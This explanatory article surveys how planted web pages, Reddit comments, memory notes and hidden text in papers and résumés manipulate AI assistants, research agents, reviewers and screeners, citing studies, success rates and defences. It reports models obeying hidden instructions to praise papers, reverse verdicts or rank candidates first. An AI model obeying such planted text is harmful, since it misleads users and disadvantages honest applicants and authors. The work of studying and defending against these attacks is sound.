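A false page usually changes what an assistant treats as true, not its values. An assistant that recommends a fictitious restaurant because a page praises the food is still trying to recommend good food. Its values would have changed if it favoured one restaurant even when its information showed that another was better. Both faults can produce the same answer, but correcting the false information fixes only the first.

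### The hot dog championship

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easy it is to plant a false claim. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, about a tip that people were doing this all over the internet. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article cited a nonexistent South Dakota championship and ranked Germain first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

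According to Germain's account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claims less than 24 hours later, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more credible.

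The title of Schneier's post is misleading, because the speed of the change suggests that the answers drew on live search. Developers don't collect a page, train a new model on it and release that model within a day. Germain had changed the text supplied to the models when they answered, so deleting his article would probably have stopped those answers once the search engines updated their results.

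He had also picked a nearly perfect data void, a subject with little competing material online. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show practically no searches for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. A similar article about the best heart surgeons would have competed with hospitals, medical journals and patient reviews. Germain's account doesn't establish how often each chatbot repeated the claim, or why Claude didn't. Claude may have retrieved the article and judged it unreliable, or it may never have retrieved it.

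News coverage soon filled the void. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader commented that he had asked Grok the question, and it answered that Germain had made up the championship to show how easily AI systems could be misled. This is only one reader's report, but it fits the mechanism. Grok now had other pages to draw on, so its answer could improve without retraining.

### Short comments on pages that assistants already use

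Germain needed a search engine to find a new page. An attacker can instead add a comment to a page that assistants already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this at Cornell Tech on three openly available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). These agents run many searches and write a report with citations. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

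The researchers wrote 176 questions on 11 topics, including how to cancel a subscription, where to eat brunch and which antivirus program to buy. Sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products. One well-placed comment can therefore influence the answers to many related questions, so an attacker doesn't have to guess a user's exact words.

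Zhang and his co-authors did not post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the extract from one frequently retrieved page on each topic. The added words praised something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. The researchers then counted how many reports named it. The overall rate is the product of two others:

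share of all reports naming the fake = share that retrieved the altered page × share of those that named the fake

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the fake after retrieving the page | Named the fake, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range highlighted in the paper's abstract covers only reports whose agent had retrieved the altered page. The overall range, 22–37%, better indicates how often a user would see the fake name. Even this range assumes that the search engine includes a particular comment in its short extract, which a real attacker cannot ensure. The researchers also chose their target pages after watching which pages each agent retrieved, whereas an attacker would have to estimate this from ordinary searches.

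A second experiment removed the first of these advantages. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of promotion to the end of up to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the fake still appeared in 30.7% of STORM's reports, 18.8% of Co-STORM's and 18.3% of OmniThink's. It might have appeared more often if the promotion had been near the top of a thread, since some of the software cuts off long pages.

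The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. When STORM retrieved the altered page about roadside assistance, it always named the fake company, but it never named the fake cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. On weight-loss supplements, the attack never reached the agents, because hardly any page with user comments came up for more than one question. The researchers think health authorities' websites may dominate those results.

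After the researchers circulated an early draft of the paper, moderators of Reddit groups about supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks on the groups. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from these groups, many about substances that American regulators have not approved. Co-STORM encountered the planted text 99 times and named the nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%). The agent is still trying to answer the question, so its values haven't changed, but a false fact about health can be dangerous.

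404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes the research as showing how to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product, because that would have meant putting false claims on the live web. They only checked which sources two commercial products cited for the same 176 questions. Sites with user-written content accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. An agent can read a page without citing it, so the OpenAI product may have been more exposed than this suggests. Germain's test is better evidence that planted text works on commercial assistants, although it involved only one page and a silly subject.

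The obvious defence is to ignore sites where anyone can write. When the researchers blocked eight of them, the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They plausibly argue that the score, which another language model assigned, misses the value of first-hand experience from ordinary people.

Looking for suspicious text worked badly. Some filters reject passages with high perplexity, meaning improbable wording. This catches the garbled strings that certain attacks produce, but the planted comments were more fluent than the real ones, so such a filter would tend to discard honest comments and keep the advertising. Zhang and colleagues also considered having a language model check each user-written extract. They estimate that this would require 7–11% more calls to the model, but don't estimate how many planted comments it would catch.

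They also compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found that the two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. They conclude that checking reports for plausibility is ineffective. A fairer comparison would have used two clean reports on the same question, since those would probably resemble each other too. Still, readers have little reason to suspect a report that adds one fake restaurant to a list of real ones.

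### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and later investigations found that it published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

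The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, proposed that the network's articles were meant for machines to read. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it. Its researchers were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they referred to the network's "potential intent". The network's huge output and small readership fit that theory, but they could also be explained by a contractor being paid per article.

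In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit asked about 15 false stories in three ways each, which United24 Media says produced 450 answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear response in 18.2%.

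*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, only four used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, while the rest treated Pravda as one side of a disagreement between sources. Only one answer told the user outright that the site itself spread disinformation.

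The difference between 33% and 5% is too large to be chance, but the two audits measured different things. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 stories, while the later study tested four of the most popular chatbots on a different mix of 13 questions. Three of those questions concerned broad claims that the press had already debunked, which are easier to answer correctly. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as if they had repeated it. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that identified disinformation, so the last criticism must concern how it sorted individual answers. Outsiders can't check this without the answers and the rules for classifying them.

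The researchers attribute the citations to data voids. All 34 appeared in answers to ten narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in answers to the three broad ones. They argue that if the network had corrupted the chatbots in general, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence about live search, but weaker evidence about training. A model that had learned a false claim during pretraining could repeat it without citing anything. Seventeen of the 21 answers that supported false claims did not cite a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, whereas nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. A lack of good search results alone doesn't explain where Gemini got the false claims. It could have found them on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. The researchers consider invention unlikely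 because several chatbots made the same false claims.

The two explanations also overlap. Propagandists can create a data void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have written about something that never happened. Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe websites until AI systems find and summarise it. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but six said he had, The Decoder reports. Somebody had planted the claim, and it spread because there was little else to find.

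Searching the web more often may have made chatbots easier to mislead in this way. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between August 2024 and August 2025, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. These changes improved some answers but added false claims to others. Refusing to discuss breaking news is unhelpful, but it prevents a chatbot from repeating planted stories about it.

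Pravda's material has also spread to sources that chatbots are more likely to rely on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to it in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. A filter that blocked only the network's own sites would miss a Wikipedia article that repeated its claims.

### Newer evidence on propaganda

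Later tests haven't settled the dispute. In November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. UTS (2025) calls this quick test anecdotal. The chatbots may have improved, or fact-checkers may simply have published articles on these particular claims since the first audit.

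NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Because the test used ten false claims from the current news, which didn't have to come from Pravda, the slight drop from 33% is weak evidence of whether the network had gained or lost influence.

In another audit from January 2026, the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda, including whether Russia's massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. According to Euronews (2026), a chatbot's likelihood of repeating propaganda depended on the language the user wrote in. Data voids could explain part of this, since a subject may have good coverage in English and little in another language. They would not explain why Alice, a Russian chatbot, censored itself. That behaviour points to its operator's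 choices rather than to planted pages.

In spring 2026, DFRLab published an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and described its results as early evidence of propaganda from state-adjacent sources. Finding the text in an archive doesn't show that it changed a model, because developers filter what they take. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model with such a filter against Russian state propaganda. Millions of other pages can also counteract planted claims about the war in Ukraine, which wasn't true of the made-up tag in the 250-document experiment.

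Other governments appear to be trying the same approach. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that purported to belong to an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. The Guardian had reported in August 2026 that the aim was to make chatbots give pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. These figures show the scale of the campaign, but not whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

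The column also claims that information a chatbot finds on the web becomes part of the model's training data, where its source is lost. That can happen, but only if the developer later collects the page and trains on it.

The campaigns are meant to change opinions, but the audits mostly count false statements. A chatbot could reject every invented story about Ukraine and still have become more sympathetic to Russia. To detect that, an auditor would have to ask questions that don't depend on disputed facts, such as whether a country should send weapons, and compare the answers with those of the same model without the suspect pages. Without that comparison, a high rate of repeated falsehoods is evidence of bad information but only weak evidence of changed values.

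### Notes that companies plant in memory

A planted page has to appear in the search results each time somebody asks a question, but an assistant can recall a note in its memory without searching. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to plant such notes for advertising.

The method relies on buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that some websites place beside their articles. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects it to ask for a summary, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant can't easily tell that the user didn't write the request, because it arrives where the user's own requests normally appear.

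Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many may have used the same tools, because Microsoft found free software that adds the buttons to a website and is advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

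Microsoft observed attempts, and doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone later received a different recommendation because of it. It demonstrates the attack with an invented website, which then appears among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. Its example of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also imaginary. The company also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its own Copilot no longer responded to several of the reported attacks. But the survey covered only links sent by email, so it would have missed buttons that people encountered only on websites.

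To show a lasting effect, a researcher would need to check that the note was saved and that it changed later answers. They could set up two identical accounts, click the button in one, and ask both the same questions in new conversations over several weeks. If the first account recommended the company in 60 of 100 answers and the second in 20, and the first fell back to 20 after the researcher deleted the note, the note would clearly have caused the difference. The laboratory attack MINJA changed answers less often than it got its text saved, so a count of saved notes would probably overstate the number of changed recommendations.

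Some of the planted notes come closer to changing an assistant's values than anything on Germain's website did. An instruction to treat a company as an authority changes how much weight the assistant gives to everything the company publishes. If two suppliers looked equally good, the assistant might consistently prefer the one it had been told to trust, and correcting a fact about either supplier wouldn't remove that preference. By contrast, the most aggressive notes that Microsoft found contained advertising copy about a product's features, which the assistant could check and reject like any other claim.

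Microsoft warns that many of these websites have comment sections and forums, and that an assistant that regards a site as authoritative may also believe the comments posted there. Nobody has shown this happening, but it would combine a planted memory with the kind of comment that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Research agents also keep notes, though only while they work on a report. Co-STORM saves the material it cites to a knowledge base, which it then uses to write the report. A planted comment that gets in once stays available for the rest of the task. In the supplements test, 97 of the 99 planted extracts that Co-STORM encountered entered the knowledge base, but fewer than half led it to name the fake compound in its report.

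Users can usually find and delete a planted note in their assistant's settings if they think to look. Microsoft advises them to check regularly and to ask the assistant to explain any recommendation that seems odd. The explanation may not help much, because the assistant could truthfully cite articles by the company that planted the note. Checking the list of saved memories is more reliable, but employees whose assistant has a company-wide memory may not be able to see or change that list.

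## Applicants, authors and students who manipulate the AI assessing them

Job applicants, authors and students write the text that an AI screener, reviewer or grader assesses, and they gain if the verdict improves. Their task is easier than that of someone who plants a web page to influence an assistant, because the AI has to read what they submit, while a planted page works only if the assistant's search finds it.

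Applicants are supposed to present themselves well, so some persuasion is legitimate. Prompt injection, in which the model follows part of the submitted text as an instruction, clearly goes beyond that. When people compete for a place, a manipulated assessment also affects the other applicants.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In peer review, researchers read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Some reviewers use AI, with or without permission. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

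In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, papers posted publicly before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science. Their authors hid the instructions in white or microscopic text, which people overlook but software extracts along with the rest.

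Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 preprints with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three gave an outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

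Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers. But his search covered public versions, so it would have missed authors who put the text only in the copy for reviewers.

The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI themselves. Lin rejects this defence because all 18 preprints asked for praise, when a trap for such reviewers would work just as well with an instruction that didn't help the author, such as telling the AI to review a different paper.

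ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ruled that hiding an instruction to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Its 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), says this holds even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use AI for their reviews. Similarly, an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. ICML did allow hidden text meant only to detect AI use.

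### The conferences' own hidden text

For its 2026 conference, ICML banned authors from using prompt injection and used software to look for it. The organisers also hid instructions of their own in the papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how they did this. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all, and to catch any who did, the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any language model to include both in its review. A person writing without AI would almost never use both phrases by chance.

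The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They checked each of these reviews by hand, then deleted them and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. They estimated the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

These 795 reviews are also good evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory. The reviewers' AI tools followed instructions hidden in papers, and the reviewers submitted the results. But getting a model to include a harmless phrase is probably easier than getting it to recommend a bad paper. There is no documented case of a hidden instruction getting a paper accepted.

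In 2026, NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers submitted to it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that reviewer Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but an AI reviewer that treats hidden text as a sign of cheating could repeat Auer's mistake with many papers.

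Most of these conferences' rules assume that a person is responsible for the review, but AAAI, a general AI conference, started giving every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones with its 2026 meeting. According to Lin, these AI reviews contain no scores, so an author can't manipulate the AI into inflating one, although a favourable summary might still influence the people who decide whether to accept the paper.

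### Tests of AI reviewers

*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions from the preprints and found no clear effect, because the model already gave the paper a very high rating. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without manipulation, and that simple planted instructions raised this to as much as 100%. An average over all papers can therefore hide how well the attack works on papers that an AI would otherwise reject.

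Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, gave 180 medical manuscripts to four models and recorded whether each model recommended acceptance or rejection. They then hid an instruction in each manuscript to recommend the opposite and asked again. In a third round, they also told the model to ignore any recommendation it found in the manuscript.

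| Model | All verdicts reversed | All verdicts reversed, with warning | Rejections turned into acceptances | Rejections turned into acceptances, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| All four | 84.4% | 76.8% | 58 of 77 | 31 of 77 |

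The models had accepted most manuscripts to begin with, so the overall figures mostly measure how easily hidden text can make a model reject a paper. Authors have a reason to try the opposite, and hidden text turned rejections into acceptances 75% of the time without the warning and 40% with it. The warning therefore seems to have helped considerably against that attack, although Tomazini and colleagues correctly conclude that it made little difference overall.

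The warning may simply have made the models harsher, which would lead them to reject more of the manipulated papers without detecting the manipulation. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), a similar warning reduced the attack's success by at most five percentage points but lowered the scores of papers without hidden text by 2.8 to 4.1 points. A model can also notice the hidden text and still be swayed by it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the text in 61.1% of manuscripts, yet changed its verdict in nearly all of them.

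Planted text can also make a model overlook errors. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) gave three models four versions of a urology paper, three of which contained deliberate flaws, and repeated every test 30 times. Hidden praise raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score from 2.5 to 5 out of 5, GPT-4o mini's from 3.1 to 4.9 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 4 to 5. The models went from never recommending acceptance to almost always recommending it. The share of tests in which they found all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%.

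Telling the models to be strict did not stop the attack. Gemini and Claude still recommended acceptance every time, and GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions but gave higher scores than it had without the hidden text. Lin found that hidden text had no effect when he asked for a negative review, but his test was informal, and asking for a negative review will also produce one for a good paper.

Some newer models are much harder to manipulate with planted text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested papers that a model had originally scored below 8. The planted text raised the score in 76.8% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 76% for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, but only 9.5% for GPT-5.4. So which model a conference chooses could matter more than how recent the model is.

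Authors can also raise the score an AI gives their paper without hiding anything in it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average. Rules against hidden text don't cover this kind of rewriting, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Authors who can repeatedly test drafts on the same kind of model that reviews them would have an advantage.

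### Hidden text in résumés

Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found an instruction in an engineer's résumé for ChatGPT to describe the applicant as exceptionally well qualified. It was written in white, and he saw it only because he had turned all the text black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Taylor said some managers admire the trick and others consider it deceitful. HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems* reports that another recruiter, Natalie Park, sees such applications almost every week and rejects them.

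Companies' estimates of how many résumés contain hidden text vary widely. Entrepreneur reports that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds such text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI. A ManpowerGroup executive told The Independent that the overall share was probably in single digits. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, put the share at 1% for the first half of 2025. These companies may be counting different things, since hidden text can be a command, a list of skills or a leftover from a template.

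Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for prompt injection. In the dataset covering the longer period, the rate was 0.6–0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

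More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden skills, qualifications or phrases from the job advertisement, but no commands. Commands appeared in roughly one in 900 résumés in the newer dataset and one in 2,500 in the older. Hidden keywords are an older trick aimed at software that matches words, which explains why the researchers found them in résumés from 2019. Zhang and colleagues classify hidden keywords as prompt injection, but they work more like the false claims on a planted web page, which misinform an AI without changing its values.

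The researchers call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. They estimate that 14% of the résumés their method flags are false alarms. They also checked 100 résumés that had passed two detection methods and found nothing hidden. A sample that small could easily miss hidden content in another 1% of résumés.

None of these figures shows that the trick gets people interviews. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare and did not test the text on working screeners. Fortune (2024) reports that a ManpowerGroup executive said the trick worked and might account for "10% or 15%" of the difference between an accepted and a rejected résumé, but this was only an opinion. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* say it doesn't influence hiring software at all. Some job seekers say it worked for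 them, but they can't know whether they would have been invited anyway.

An employer could test whether hidden text in résumés affects its AI screener by running flagged résumés through it twice, with and without the text. Nobody has published such a test on a real applicant pool, so there is little evidence that the well-documented attempts to manipulate hiring have succeeded.

### Tests of AI screeners

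Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job. In one pool, every candidate had five years of experience, and in the other, half had ten years and half had five. The researchers added either a sentence of general praise or a command to rank the candidate above everyone else. The table shows how many places a candidate gained on average when no other résumé in the pool contained added text.

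| Model | Added text | Equal pool | Mixed pool, ten years' experience | Mixed pool, five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Command | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The average place among ten candidates is 5.5, so a gain of 4.1 places brings an average candidate close to the top. Candidates with less experience start lower and can gain more places. Their average starting place could be no lower than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 means they finished at about 1.5 or better on average. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates occasionally outrank stronger ones, but this was the usual result with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a command.

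The advantage shrank as more candidates added the text. In the equal pool, DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings hardly changed once about 80% of candidates had done so, because they could not all move up. But this offers no protection while the practice is rare, as it still seems to be from the employers' figures.

The experiment covered one job, one template and two models, one of them a small model from 2024. Real résumés differ in many more ways, which could make a single sentence matter less. But the experiment used only short, simple sentences, and a determined applicant could try many versions on a chatbot before applying.

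### Who loses an interview

Suppose 200 equally qualified people apply for ten interviews, and an AI screener chooses who gets one. Without manipulation, each has a 5% chance. If 20 of them plant text in their résumés, and it gets an interview for 30% of them, or six people, the other 194 applicants compete for the remaining four places.

| Group | Expected interviews without planted text | Expected interviews with planted text |
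|---|---|---|
| 20 applicants who plant text | 1 | 6.3 |
| 180 honest applicants | 9 | 3.7 |

The honest applicants lose about five interviews between them, and each one's chance of getting an interview falls from 5% to about 2%. Those who lost an interview can't tell that they did, since most of the 180 would have been turned down anyway. The employer may not notice either, because in this example the people it interviews are as good as the ones it missed. If the people who planted text were less qualified, the employer would be worse off too.

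An honest applicant who knew these numbers would have a strong incentive to cheat, because applicants who plant text currently have about a 31% chance. If every applicant planted text, each would again have a 5% chance, though the planted text might also make the screener a worse judge.

This example assumes that 10% of applicants plant text, which is ManpowerGroup's higher figure. If only 1% did, as data from Greenhouse and hireEZ suggest, that would be two of the 200 applicants, and the honest applicants together would lose about half an interview. The 30% success rate is also an assumption, since nobody has measured it in real hiring.

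### AI graders and legal decisions

A student who raises a mark by manipulating an AI grader may not take a place from anyone, but the mark becomes less useful to whoever relies on it. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small test in which GPT-4.1 graded 100 essays by ninth-grade pupils, each with and without a planted instruction to award full marks. The instruction added an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains from 2 to 16. The grader had no protection against such text, so the test shows what could happen with a careless set-up. The study does not document any student raising a real mark this way.

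The teacher's own instructions can also distort the marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) compared AI graders with people on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best set-up differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. But a short introduction telling the AI to be a strict grader raised the average error to at least 8 points for 14 of 17 openly released models, and three stopped grading.

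On a second exam, the same introduction made ten models worse at grading and seven better, because those seven had been too generous. A teacher who adds a stern instruction to protect a grader from manipulation could therefore do more damage than the students who try to manipulate it. Testing the new wording on exams that people have already graded would show whether it helps.

Research on legal decisions has focused more on irrelevant persuasion than on planted commands. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement but kept the facts of each case the same. Emotional appeals sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors treated them as evidence of guilt or inconsistency. The jurors' assigned political views also strongly affected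 how severe their verdicts were.

So a defendant's plea may influence an AI without helping the defendant, unlike the irrelevant phrases that reversed Delphi's moral verdicts in the visitor's favour. Other studies test details that shouldn't matter. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) keeps the facts of a crime fixed and varies details such as gender or the level of the court, while *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tests whether a person's status affects the judgment. It also notes that irrelevant numbers, even from rigged dice, have influenced people's sentencing decisions, so an AI would have to be compared with real judges, not perfect ones. These studies are all simulations, and none documents a real case in which a party manipulated an AI that was helping a court.

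### Finding hidden text

Extracting a document's plain text lets a person see white letters, as Taylor's black font did, but it doesn't protect the AI, which usually reads the extracted text anyway. To protect the AI, the software also has to compare the extracted text with the visible page and remove whatever a human reader couldn't see.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text. One looks for signs such as tiny letters and colours that match the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious passages are an attempt at manipulation. The other gives a model both the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and has it find any text that is missing from the pictures.

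| Detector | Flagged résumés that really had planted text | Time per résumé | Cost per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of hiding, then a language model | 86.1% | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 |
| Page images compared with extracted text | 92.7% | 24.8 seconds | $0.0134 |

The false alarms included decorative text, fragments of watermarks and, for the second detector, visible text that the model wrongly reported as hidden. An employer that rejected every flagged applicant would reject some honest people because of the template they chose. Deleting the hidden text and assessing the rest would avoid this, and at these prices even the more expensive method would add less than $3 to the cost of assessing 200 applicants.

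General-purpose detectors did far worse. In a test with 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained planted text, PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor found seven. Both mainly detect commands, and most of the planted text was ordinary keywords. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained planted text, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 8,600 applicants.

Attacks are also hard to detect in scientific papers because some papers discuss prompt injection and quote examples. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* describes a check that finds suspicious passages and then verifies whether they are addressed to the reviewer. It raised no false alarms on 30 papers without an attack, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. At a large conference, that rate would affect hundreds of authors.

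### Separating instructions and training models to resist

Removing hidden text doesn't stop commands written in visible text. *ResumeShield* (2026) therefore treats all hiding techniques as exploiting the same weakness: the model can take an applicant's text as an instruction. Its defence keeps the employer's instructions and the applicant's text in separate channels, but David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that current models don't strictly enforce such a boundary. Separation also can't stop applicants from adding false keywords, because the model is supposed to use the skills they list as evidence.

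Developers can also train models to resist manipulation. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden text raised the average rating AI reviewers gave from 5.72 to 7.33. A reviewer trained to withstand such text did better than the original system against all three types of attacker tested.

Some models now treat planted text as a reason for suspicion. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well AI judges chose the better of two answers when the wrong one carried a note claiming that somebody had already verified it. The note raised a Claude Haiku model's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model counted it against the answer. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell for the same note 77.3% of the time. An employer that uses a small model to save money may therefore get one that is easier to manipulate.

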